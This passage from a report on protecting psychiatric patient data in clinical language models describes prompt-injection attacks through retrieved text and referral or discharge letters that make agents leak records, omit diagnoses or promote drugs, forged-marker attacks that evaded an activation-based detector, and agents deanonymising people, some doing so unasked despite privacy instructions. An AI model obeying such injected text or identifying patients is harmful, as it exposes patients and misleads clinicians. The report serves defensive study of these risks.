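| Meditron-70B | 94.0% | 53.1% | 81.2% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 94.0% | 64.1% | 92.2% |

Models with extra medical training had the four highest rates of serious harm from retrieved text. A clinic shouldn't assume that such training makes a model safer.

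The difference between direct and retrieved attacks is more reliable than the exact percentages, which come from only 67 direct and 64 retrieved test cases per model. The grading model also gave unreadable results 27% of the time, and the researchers counted these as unsafe, which may inflate the higher rates in particular. Every retrieved case already included a poisoned document, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an attacker could get one into a clinic's system.

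The defences in the benchmark included a stricter standing instruction and small models that rewrote the question or cleaned the retrieved text. None worked well across all models. Combining them lowered the rate of serious harm caused by retrieved text in Meditron-70B from 53.1% to 37.5%, but raised the share of harmless questions the model refused from 16.0% to 33.6%.

### Checking clinical judgements against the patient's findings

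*The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) found that teams of agents discussing a case don't reliably catch a false note. The researchers inserted misleading passages into 591 medical exam questions and measured how often a correct answer changed to the one the attacker wanted. With Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded 52.2% of the time against a single model and 60.9% against a team. With Qwen3.8-27B, a team resisted attacks slightly better than a single model. Teams offer little protection because every agent reads the same false passage, so they can all make the same mistake.

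Yet when the researchers showed a misled model the false passage on its own and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. They built a defence based on this check. A small model first separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgement supports the system's answer, a larger model checks every judgement against the findings and removes those they don't support. The system then answers again.

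This defence reduced the attack success rate to between 4% and 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on questions without an attack. An attacker who could rewrite the passage up to five times after seeing the answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The defence also removed some true notes that the checking model couldn't confirm. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the defence cut it to 52%.

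The defence may work less well in psychiatry because it does not verify findings, and many psychiatric findings are things that the patient or a relative reported. A false recommendation to stop lithium might fail the check, but an invented report that the patient had stopped taking lithium would count as a finding. Sakib and colleagues tested the defence only on clinical decisions, not on whether it prevents records from leaking.

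### Small local models and the strongest models

The strongest commercial models resist injection better than the open-weight models a clinic is likely to run, although the gap depends on the models compared. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B, running locally, and 4.1% with Haiku 5.5, a commercial model. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents handle work such as email, banking and travel.

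Dziemian and colleagues found a much wider gap when they reran attacks that had worked on at least one model against every model, including the one each attack came from. These attacks succeeded 53% of the time against the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. In the original competition, however, attacks succeeded most often against a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a rate of 8.5%. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

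Larger open-weight models are not reliably better at resisting prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026), attacks on seven models with 8 to 120 billion weights succeeded between 52.9% and 63.9% of the time, with no clear advantage for the larger models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that attacks succeeded more often as models grew within the Qwen3 and Gemma-4 families. A very small model may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions because it lacks the ability, which is also why it fails at the clinician's task.

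A low success rate can still be too high if an attacker is able to keep trying. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the competition, at 0.5% per attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so someone sending letters to a clinic would probably succeed less often. Even so, using a stronger model does not remove the need to limit what the agent can do.

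### Limiting what the agent can reach

A clinic can give an agent only the tools its task requires. An agent that summarises referrals needs to read a letter and save a draft, but not to search all records or send email. If the steps are always the same, ordinary software can carry them out and use the model only to write the summary. The model then has no tools for an attacker to misuse.

Limiting each session to one patient would have stopped the referral letter from exposing someone else's record. Goh and colleagues recommend keeping a separate memory for each user, but a clinician sees many patients, so the agent should also clear its memory between patients. The record system has to enforce the limit, because a model told to stay within one record may still open others. Some tasks, such as reviewing a waiting list, need several records and would require separate permission. The limit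 doesn't protect the patient whose record is open, who may be the person a former partner wants to read about.

Removing every way to send data out protects that patient too. The clinic can block the server's outgoing connections, remove email and web tools, and stop reports from loading outside images. The agent can still draft a letter for a clinician to send, but the draft might contain something it shouldn't.

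If an agent has to send messages, the clinic can separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that decides what to do. In the design by Xu and colleagues, a planner sees only the user's request and fixes the list of actions before the agent reads any documents. If a clinician asks the agent to email a summary to a colleague, the plan contains one email and nothing in the letter can add another. Ordinary code then allows an action only if

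a ∈ G(q) for every a

where q is the user's request, G(q) is the set of values stated in it, and a is any detail that determines whom or what the action affects, such as a recipient or record number. The letter therefore can't supply a new address.

The researchers compared this design with four others on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had 12 billion weights or fewer. The other four designs all rely on the agent's own model to write some of the rules or plans that the software enforces. The table shows results for 13,935 attacks in AgentDojo.

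| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,322 | 50.2% |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 676 | 40.6% |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls | 435 | 35.7% |
| DRIFT | A plan and a checklist | 214 | 34.9% |
| CaMeL | A program to run | 20 | 27.2% |
| CapLite | A list of actions, which fixed rules then check | 0 | 29.0% |

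Small models often wrote permissions that let attacks through. CaMeL's software checks on the model-written program were effective, but one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of trials. A clinic with a small local model should therefore write the permissions itself rather than rely on the model to write them.

Stopping every attack left the agent able to complete only 29% of its tasks, none of which were clinical. The design also leaves the text of messages and answers unprotected. A hidden instruction could still distort the summary, or put another patient's details in an email to the right colleague if the agent can read them. The one-patient limit is therefore still necessary.

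### Human approval and detection

Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician approve high-impact actions, such as changing a medication list or making a referral. Approval works best when the screen shows exactly what the agent will send and to whom. A clinician who approves dozens of correct actions a day may stop reading them closely, so a clinic should require approval only for the few actions that matter most.

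Approval is weaker protection against a misleading summary, because nothing in the summary shows that a diagnosis is missing. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions, hidden in discharge letters and medical images, that told a model to leave out the patient's illnesses. Two physicians who read a sample of the resulting summaries flagged almost none. They didn't have the original records, which would have helped, but clinicians use summaries partly to avoid reading those records.

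The same study tested a way to detect injections from the model's internal activity. After Gemma-3-27B wrote an answer, a second model translated the activity behind each token into plain language. A third model, which never saw the discharge letter, looked for signs of manipulation in either that translation or the answer alone. The table shows how often the third model detected attacks in 50 letters. Attackers either wrote the instruction as an office style guide or forged the markers that developers use to separate parts of the text.

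| Attack | Found in internal activity | Found in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out illnesses, style guide | 98% | 4% |
| Leave out illnesses, forged markers | 90% | 2% |
| Promote certain drugs, style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Promote certain drugs, forged markers | 14% | 0% |

The detector did worst on the forged markers that promoted drugs, although this attack changed the recommendation in all 50 cases. With Llama-3.3-70B, it flagged this attack no more often than clean letters. Hauke and colleagues measured manipulated summaries and drug advice, so it is unclear whether the detector would catch an instruction to send out a record. They also didn't test attackers who tried to evade it.

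Local deployment makes this defence easier to use, since the defence requires access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services rarely provide. It is slow because the second model has to describe the activity behind every token in the answer.

Simpler filters that look for suspicious wording can miss attacks that read like ordinary clinical text. The filter in Kearns's redesign blocked two of 20 free-text attacks, both crude commands, and missed instructions written as physicians' notes. Sakib and colleagues found that PromptArmor, a tool that removes injected instructions, flagged none of the misleading texts from *MPIB*.

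Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose one letter in 1,000 contains an injection, and the detector matches its best result on Gemma, catching 98% of injections and wrongly flagging 2% of clean letters. About 5% of its alarms would be real. A clinic that receives 50 letters a day would have to check about one false alarm daily, which is manageable if staff have time to compare the flagged summary with the letter.

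## Removing identity from psychiatric dialogue

A leak from a model's weights does less harm if the training text no longer identifies anyone. De-identification, which means removing or changing identifying details, works fairly well for names, dates and addresses. It works less well for psychiatric dialogue, because a patient's story can identify them even after every name is removed.

### How a story identifies someone

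Suppose a therapist's record contains this invented passage:

> She ran a bakery in Port Ellery with her brother Anselm for nineteen years. He stopped speaking to her after their father's funeral in March. Two weeks later the bakery burned down. She now hears his voice in the extractor fan, blaming her for the fire, and avoids her own kitchen.

Each of these facts is a quasi-identifier, a detail that does not identify anyone by itself but reduces the number of possible matches when combined with others. Privacy researchers use k for the number of people in a population who match everything the attacker knows. In a region of a million people, k might be 50 if the attacker knows that the patient is a woman who ran a bakery with her brother. If the attacker also knows that the bakery later burned down, k might fall to 1.

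Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated this narrowing with the records of 133,262 synthetic patients. They revealed up to 11 facts about each of 5,000 patients, such as age group, marital status and main diagnosis. By the end, k had fallen below 5 for 79.9% of them, typically after seven facts, and 64.6% were unique. Four facts were typically enough when the rarest, such as an unusual diagnosis, came first. The simulation used only coded facts, so k could fall faster in a transcript full of life events. An attacker would need a database with the same facts about everyone, which few outsiders have, but a local newspaper might be enough to identify a patient who mentions a bakery fire.

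Therapy also produces a lot of text about each person. The data set in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) contains 1,610 sessions from 37 clients, with about 6,600 speaking turns per client, counting both speakers.

A patient's manner of speech can also identify them. A former partner may recognise a favourite phrase, and someone with access to the original records can search for it. In *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, Lison and Anderson (2025) counter such searches by finding word sequences that occur in fewer than k documents and having a language model reword them. This worked on court cases and Wikipedia biographies. However, Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych (2025) point out in *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* that in psychiatry, rewording can hide features of speech that matter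 for diagnosis.

Therapy transcripts can also expose people who never agreed to therapy or to the use of their family's story. Patients describe their partners' affairs, their children's illnesses and their managers' drinking. Anyone who recognises one of these people can often work out who the patient is. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) replaced identifying details in 77 sessions with placeholders such as [HUSBAND]. This keeps the conversation readable, but a reader can still tell that the man being discussed is the patient's husband.

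### One passage, three treatments

Masking replaces identifiers with placeholders. In free rewriting, a language model retells the passage with different details. Structured rewriting breaks the passage into clinical facts and their circumstances, then changes the circumstances and writes a new text. The table shows how each method might change the bakery passage.

| Treatment | Result | What still points to the patient |
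|---|---|---|
| Masking | She ran a bakery in [PLACE] with her brother [NAME] for [DURATION]. He stopped speaking to her after their father's funeral in [MONTH]. Two weeks later the bakery burned down. She now hears his voice in the extractor fan, blaming her for the fire, and avoids her own kitchen. | The whole story; anyone who remembers the fire could name both siblings |
| Free rewriting | She and her sister owned a seaside café for almost twenty years. They fell out when their mother died, and soon afterwards a fire destroyed the café. She hears her sister in the ventilation, accusing her of causing it, and no longer cooks. | The order of events: family business, a parent's death, rift, fire, accusing voice |
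| Structured rewriting | She works in a school office. For some weeks she has heard a former colleague's voice when the photocopier runs, blaming her for a lost file, and she avoids the copying room. | The symptom, roughly when it began, and her avoidance |

The structured version protects her best but omits the death, the rift and the fire, which a therapist would want to know about. If the bereavement mattered to the diagnosis, the rewriting program would have to keep it, and she would be easier to identify.

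### The Anonpsy experiment

*Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) tests structured rewriting on psychiatric case histories. A 120-billion-parameter language model running locally turns each history into a graph of symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and past illnesses. Links connect symptoms to diagnoses and causes to effects. A timeline counts days before and after the current visit, so it needs no calendar dates.

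The program divides the circumstances of each symptom into situation, thought, emotion and behaviour, and rewrites those that appear in the history. It also changes the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and occupation within limits that keep the diagnosis possible. For example, a patient with antisocial personality disorder must remain an adult. It changes test scores only within the same clinical range. The program then writes a new history from the altered graph.

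For comparison, the same language model rewrote each history freely, with instructions to preserve the diagnoses and the order of symptoms while changing life events and personal details. It then checked its own draft for anything recognisable.

The histories came from a published collection of 92 teaching cases, from which Lim and Kim excluded two that involved more than one person. Five psychiatrists judged the risk of re-identification in ten of the remaining 90 cases, giving 50 pairs of ratings. For each case, they read the original and then scored both rewrites from 1 (no risk) to 5 (very high risk). A score of 3 meant that someone who knew the patient might suspect the text was about that patient. The psychiatrists also diagnosed patients from another set of ten cases, and GPT-5 repeated the tests on all 90.

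| Measure | Original | Free rewriting | Structured rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-identification risk, psychiatrists (1–5) | – | 2.80 | 1.54 |
| Re-identification risk, GPT-5 (1–5) | – | 1.99 | 1.66 |
| Match with correct diagnoses, psychiatrists (0–1) | 0.725 | 0.743 | 0.719 |
| Match with correct diagnoses, GPT-5 (0–1) | 0.644 | 0.662 | 0.567 |
| Similarity of meaning to the original | – | 0.790 | 0.718 |

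The psychiatrists found the free rewrite closer to the original in 41 of 50 comparisons, and none of them gave a structured rewrite more than 3. Masking kept the text most similar to the original, with a similarity score of 0.902.

The psychiatrists' comments help explain the difference. One free rewrite kept a distinctive course of treatment, in which antidepressants failed, the doctor added clomipramine, and sexual side effects followed. Structured rewriting had more trouble when the illness itself was distinctive. Two raters gave one such text a 3 because it mentioned Lyme disease, and clinicians might remember a patient by that detail. In a case of severe obsessive-compulsive disorder, both rewrites brought the original patient to mind.

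Lim and Kim found no statistically significant loss of diagnostic content, but ten cases are too few to rule out a moderate loss. GPT-5's diagnoses matched the correct ones less well for structured rewrites than for originals. A test across all three versions found a difference, but pairwise comparisons did not. The psychiatrists judged the correct diagnosis consistent with the text slightly less often for structured rewrites (90%) than for the other two versions (96%).

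GPT-5's ratings showed a much smaller privacy advantage than the psychiatrists' did. Neither GPT-5 nor the psychiatrists tried to identify a real person. They judged resemblance to a text they had just read, whereas a relative would have years of knowledge about the patient that no teaching case contains. The program also leaves the timing of symptoms and treatments largely unchanged, so someone with pharmacy records might still match a patient by drugs and intervals, which the experiment did not test.

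The graph could be less reliable for ordinary notes, which are often fragmentary, than for teaching cases, which are complete and well written. A bigger obstacle for a clinic that wants to train a model on dialogue is that Anonpsy produces a third-person case history, without the patient's own words or the therapist's replies.

### Why speech is harder than notes

Software that detects identifiers in therapy sessions usually works on an automatic transcript, and transcription errors can hide the identifiers. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) created synthetic dialogues in 11 languages, including individual and group therapy. They converted the dialogues to computer-generated speech and transcribed them with Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. In one example, a Paris postcode became "75,002", which a rule that searches for five digits in a row would miss, and a passport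 number came out partly in words.

Roller and colleagues trained detectors on the written and the transcribed dialogues and scored them by F1, which combines the share of identifiers found with the share of detections that were correct. The average was 89.3 out of 100 on written dialogues and 85.5 on transcripts. On ten real telephone calls between friends and relatives, the two detectors scored 73.9 and 72.6. Much of this drop came from mislabelled identifiers, such as a postcode labelled as a phone number. These errors hardly matter if the software removes the identifiers anyway. The scores were 85.4 and 83.5 when labels were ignored.

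Even a perfect score would leave most of the bakery story in place, because Roller and colleagues labeled only some indirect identifiers. These included relationships, such as "father" or "colleague". Group therapy contained 308 relationships and 276 names, while one set of insurance calls contained 6 relationships and 432 names.

Patients also reveal details gradually. A patient may mention a brother early in one session, his seat on the town council an hour later, and the fire three weeks after that. The *DialogPII* detector processes only a couple of neighbouring sentences at a time. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) points out that open clinical tools were built to process one note at a time, and presents an engine for whole collections. Using the same false name for Anselm throughout keeps the sessions coherent, but also helps a reader connect the details.

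Current practice relies largely on masking identifiers, with varying amounts of checking by hand. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) used 420 real sessions with people who had serious mental illness, averaging about 180 turns each. The researchers transcribed the recordings locally with Whisper, masked identifiers with Microsoft's Presidio and kept only the masked text. Discarding the audio removes the patient's voice, which can identify them, but also the tone that a supervisor would use to judge empathy. Keeping measurements of the audio instead does not solve the problem, because an attacker can reconstruct the speech from some of the measurements used in diagnosis, according to Mandal and colleagues.

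*The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026) describes a remote counselling clinic where the team moved recordings to local storage within a day and corrected the transcripts after processing. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025), another team added a list of local place names to its detection software.

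Checking by hand alone is not enough either. In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, reviewers of Korean patients' written answers found 42 that contained names. Software then flagged 720 possible identifiers, and a second look confirmed 19 more answers with a name or birth date. The first review had missed almost a third of the 61 answers that needed changing.

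A clinic should test its de-identification software on its own transcripts before relying on it. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detector that found 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

### Language models that look for the person

Re-identification used to take an expert a lot of time. A language model can now extract clues from a text, search for matches and compare the candidates. How well this works depends heavily on what outside information exists.

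Researchers working with clinical text have mostly measured steps towards identifying a patient, rather than identification itself. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that US de-identification rules overlook the links between a patient's identity and the details left in a note. According to Censinet, a healthcare security company, the researchers used 222,949 de-identified notes from 170,283 patients, and their models could predict six characteristics, including sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance. To name a patient, an attacker would still need a list of people with those characteristics.

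The attacker in *PrivMeSA* (2026) uses a language model to read the messages about an emergency department visit, combine facts from different messages and match them against a registry of 205,504 patients. *PrivMeSA* counts a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer people match. The registry is de-identified, so the attack finds records without names. A hospital employee or insurer might have an equivalent list with names.

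Success rates for naming people come from studies that matched interviews about work to information on the public web. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals after removing identifiers. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes matching scientists' published papers to the research projects they mentioned in the interviews. According to Wen and Li's *AgentDoxx* (2026), this identified 6 of 24 scientists who had described a specific project. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. Such attacks are cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), running an agent on one anonymised online profile cost $1 to $4.

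To measure success more precisely, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people who had revealed their identities on Reddit. The five strongest agents, which could each run up to ten web searches, named 47% to 48% of these people. Two of the five used open-weight models. Without web search, three open-weight models named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

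Wen and Li masked a sample of interviews in which agents had identified the person, and at least one agent still did so in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the agents' average success rate, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

These rates would probably be much lower for psychiatric patients. Wen and Li chose people with public web pages and built the interviews from those pages, whereas few patients have a public page about their breakdown. The 3.4% from real interviews may be a better guide to how often a stranger could identify patients, though it counts only verified matches. Neither figure applies to a former partner, who could recognise the patient without searching the web.

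An agent may also identify a patient without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines whether agents infer identities as a by-product of harmless analysis. Telling an agent to respect privacy only partly prevents this. In one of Wen and Li's tests, the instruction cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it. A clinic that analyses transcripts with an agent should therefore turn off web search.

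*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes a defence for interviews. A language model determines the interview's main subject, keeps the details about it, and generalizes the rest, especially phrases that someone could search for online. This suits interviews about work better than therapy sessions, where the identifying event is often the main subject and so would be kept.

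A clinic can also estimate each transcript's re-identification risk before using it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) simulates an attacker and produces a shortlist of possible patients that contains the right one with a chosen level of confidence. The clinic can rewrite or leave out any transcript that leaves only a few candidates. The simulated attacker has only the outside data included in the audit, so the audit would miss the risk that a patient's brother recognizes the patient from memory.

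### Pseudonyms in training data

Pseudonymisation replaces real identifiers with realistic false ones, such as "Martin" for "Anselm". Detection software can miss identifiers, as the tool in the Yale study sometimes did, and a missed name is harder to spot among false names than among placeholders. If the model memorises a passage, it will usually repeat the false name.

Training on pseudonymised text can have little effect on a model's performance. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis, 2024) trained and compared 300 models on five tasks using Swedish hospital records, and found that pseudonymised text remained as useful as the original. These models label or classify text, so the result may not fully apply to models that generate it. Pseudonymisation software can also damage the data, for example by mistaking "fracture" for a surname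 and replacing it. Language models that de-identify text can introduce similar errors, and *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) presents a way to measure clinically important changes.

Replacing names with pseudonyms leaves the rest of a patient's story unchanged. Some real names would also remain, since a tool that finds 97% of them would miss 300 in every 10,000. Even with the pseudonym "Martin" in the bakery passage, a model trained on it could complete a prompt about a fire after a funeral by mentioning the voice in the extractor fan. A relative who wrote that prompt would still recognize the patient.

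### Synthetic conversations

The privacy of a synthetic conversation depends on what data the model that wrote it was exposed to. The safest method starts from an invented patient, so it uses no clinic records. Roller and colleagues gave a language model made-up ages, occupations and personalities, and had it write the dialogue. But the dialogues were repetitive, and the team had to correct recurring names, institutions and plots by hand.

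Other methods start from real people's words. Mandal and colleagues list data sets made by expanding patients' written questions into full conversations, turning counselling reports into dialogue, or imitating a few example interviews. Details from the source can pass into the result, as in the free rewrite of the bakery passage. If a clinic instead fine-tunes a model on its transcripts and has it generate new ones, the model may reproduce passages it has memorised. Vakili and colleagues describe this risk as poorly understood.

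Synthetic conversations can also teach a model poor habits. In *Psy-Insight* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), psychology experts and students compared counselling sessions by humans with sessions written by ChatGPT, and found the synthetic ones shallow in empathy and too focused on solving problems. Human counsellors replied briefly and encouraged the client to talk, while ChatGPT tended to give long advice straight away. These habits matter most in a model that talks to patients. A model that only suggests a diagnosis has less need of good replies, but it may struggle with real patients if the synthetic patients in its training data describe their symptoms like a textbook.

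*Psy-Insight* takes its dialogues from books, blogs and websites, which gives a clinic human conversations that don't come from its own patients' records. Adding a smaller number of real transcripts to synthetic ones can also improve results. Mandal and colleagues cite a study in which synthetic interviews improved the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder when combined with real ones. The real transcripts still need as much protection as they would if the clinic used them alone.

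A clinic that generates conversations from real cases should search the output for wording copied from its records. It should also ask a clinician who knows the patients to read a sample, because the search would miss identifying details that had only been slightly changed, such as a bakery that had become a café.

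## Training methods and tests that limit leakage

Even a carefully rewritten transcript can keep part of a patient's story, so a clinic also needs to limit how much of its records the model stores. It can add noise during training, suppress particular content afterwards, or leave the records out of training. If it does train on records, it should try to extract patient data from the finished model before anyone else has access to it.

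### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. As Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

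P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This must hold whichever data set has the extra record. The probabilities come from random choices during training, and a small ε means that the extra record hardly changes them. The term δ allows for rare failures and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full could meet the definition with a δ of that size.

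A limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose an attacker guesses "member" whenever the trained model falls in the set S. The probability of that guess is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not. Substituting these into the inequality gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table does not account for δ. Its last column shows how sure an attacker could become that someone was a patient, starting from 50% certainty.

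| ε | Most members detected at 1% false positives | Most detected at 0.01% false positives | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.02% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% | 88% |
| 6 | No useful limit | 4.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | No useful limit | No useful limit | Over 99.9% |

The limit that differential privacy places on leakage applies to every attacker, including one who has the weights and knows all the other training records. Merging or quantising the model later can't weaken this limit, because those steps don't use the records again. But differential privacy does not hide general patterns. If a model learns that people on a certain drug often gain weight, it can be used to infer that a patient on that drug may have gained weight, whether or not their record was in the training data.

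### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

To train privately, the program first computes a separate gradient g for each record in a batch and clips it to a maximum length C:

g̃ = g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

With the clipping limit C set to 1, the program shrinks a gradient of length 8 from a transcript full of unusual names to length 1, and leaves a gradient of length 0.6 from a routine note unchanged. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every trained weight's total, and updates the model with the result. One record can change the sum by at most C, which the noise hides, but a pattern that occurs in thousands of records adds up and stands out from the noise.

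Each training step uses some of the privacy budget, so the program keeps a running total of ε and stops at the chosen limit. Choosing each batch at random reduces the amount a step uses, because a record that wasn't drawn can't have influenced that step. The ε values of separate models trained on the same records also add up. If a clinic trains a new version every month, the total rises each time for patients who remain in the data, and an attacker can compare the versions.

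The total noise grows with the number of trained weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a higher adapter rank improved their models when they trained without differential privacy but made them worse at ε = 1. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes a method that chooses which weights to update, and reports better results than earlier methods under the same privacy guarantee.

### Protecting a patient with twenty notes

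The guarantee covers whatever the developer counts as one record. If a record is a single note, removing a patient with twenty notes means applying the inequality twenty times, so the factor e^ε becomes e^(20ε). A note-level ε of 2 then becomes an ε of 40 for the patient, which is practically no protection. Guaranteeing the patient an ε of 2 this way would require an ε of 0.1 for each note.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares this approach with one that clips each person's combined contribution. A clinic can also merge all of a patient's notes into one record before training, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with X-ray reports. Both methods give every patient the same guarantee but leave fewer independent contributions to outweigh the noise. In the psychotherapy data set described earlier, which has only 37 clients, noise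 large enough to hide one client would probably also hide most of what the model could usefully learn.

Differential privacy gives relatives and colleagues mentioned in the notes less protection than the patients themselves. As Szep and colleagues point out, it protects the person who contributed a record, regardless of whom the record describes. If three siblings in treatment all talk about their mother, her details appear in three records and the guarantee for her is three times weaker.

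### Four defences on the Munich discharge summaries

Szep and colleagues compared four defences on the hospital discharge summaries described earlier. One was private training with ε = 6 for each record. The others act specifically on names:

- Unlearning takes a trained model, lowers its scores for selected names and trains it to match the lowered scores. The team used 6,000 names, none of them among those the test later recovered.
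- Regularisation applies the same correction during fine-tuning, alternating it with ordinary training.
- Preference training (direct preference optimisation) shows the trained model pairs of passages, one with real names and one with the names masked, and raises the probability of the masked version relative to the other. The team used 5,636 pairs.

The table shows how many names each model completed correctly when given the preceding text and the name's first letter. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans matched the doctors' plans. Figures for the fine-tuned models with 1 billion weights are averages over five training runs, or three for private training. The larger models had one run each.

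| Model | Training | Correct completions | Distinct names | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | None | 25 | 15 | 0.523 |
| | Ordinary | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.719 |
| | Private | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.701 |
| | Unlearning | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.700 |
| | Preference | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.721 |
| 8 billion weights | None | 83 | 41 | 0.399 |
| | Ordinary | 48 | 29 | 0.739 |
| | Private | 50 | 29 | 0.715 |
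| | Unlearning | 51 | 22 | 0.635 |
| | Preference | 3 | 3 | 0.701 |

Szep and colleagues conclude that even the most effective methods reduce direct memorisation by only about 40%. That figure is based on the fall from 45.6 to 27.3 in the smaller model, and it is shaky. Excluding the outlying ordinary run described earlier lowers the ordinary average to about 34 and the reduction to about 20%. The untuned model already completed 25 names, so even a perfect defence might not have gone much lower than 27.3. The number of distinct names hardly changed.

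Private training also did not protect against an attacker who sampled 32 outputs per prompt. In one run of the smaller model, that attack produced 1,109 correct completions after private training and 849 after ordinary training. Adding preference training after private training lowered the count only slightly, to 1,098. The team also found private training unstable, and it often needed larger batches and more time.

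Regularisation made leakage much worse. In the only regularised run on these summaries, the smaller model correctly completed 6,841 names, of which only 142 were distinct. The researchers attribute this to the conflict between the two training goals.

Preference training had a much larger effect in the larger model, where it cut completions from 48 to 3. The untuned model completed 83 without having seen the records, so the tuned model has learned to avoid writing names, including ones it could guess. It may still store names that it doesn't write. In the smaller model, this avoidance depended on the prompt. With the plain prefix, preference training lowered the number of training names appearing anywhere in the outputs from 1,604 to 1,163. With the data-recovery prompt described earlier, which seems to draw out mostly guesses, the number fell only from 46,186 to 45,124.

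A more basic weakness of the three name-based defences, for psychiatric dialogue, is that someone must list what the model should suppress. A list of names would not include a detail such as a family bakery that burned down after a funeral. Of the four methods, only private training covers such details, because it limits the influence of the whole record. For meaningful protection, a clinic would need an ε much smaller than 6, applied to each patient.

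### What private training costs in accuracy

The loss of accuracy can be small on simple tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models with 11 to 42 million weights to recognise abnormalities in radiology reports. On chest X-ray reports, private adapters at ε = 10 reached an F1 score of up to 0.89, compared with 0.90 for ordinary adapters and about 0.96 for ordinary training of all the weights. Using adapters therefore lowered the score more than adding privacy did. The scores may be too high for every version, because another program produced the reference labels and the measure also gives credit for recognising that a common abnormality is absent. An ε of 10 is also a very weak privacy guarantee, and the team ran no membership attacks.

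Private training is harder for dialogue. *PrivMedChat* (2026) reports the perplexity of medical chatbots, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Perplexity fell from 37.3 before fine-tuning to 20.0 with ordinary training and to between 24.3 and 25.3 with private training, which kept about two-thirds of the improvement in loss. The best private model showed no statistically significant drop in how closely its answers matched the reference answers, but the private models tended to favour the most common category in a classification test. That would be a serious fault in a tool meant to notice unusual diagnoses.

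A drop in accuracy after private training may come mostly from the fine-tuning itself rather than the privacy protection. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 57.4% of clinical knowledge questions correctly before fine-tuning, 26.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on clinical text, and 21.5% after private fine-tuning. A clinic should therefore compare a privately trained model with both the untuned model and an ordinary fine-tuned one.

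The study most relevant to psychiatry gives little evidence that adding noise during training protected the training data. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model on synthetic conversations divided among several simulated institutions, each of which added noise to its updates. The loss attack had an AUC of 0.7245 with noise at ε = 1 and 0.7374 without noise. An attack based on the least predictable tokens did slightly better with noise (0.6945) than without it (0.6920).

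The reported ε may also understate the privacy loss. Xue and colleagues give a noise formula that covers a single update, but their standard training lasted 100 rounds. The formula in the radiology paper also leaves out the number of steps. Unless the software tracked the privacy budget separately, both models have weaker guarantees than the papers state. A clinic should ask for the full calculation, including what counts as one record, before relying on a reported ε.

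### Unlearning a patient's record

One common unlearning method minimises

L = −L_forget + L_retain

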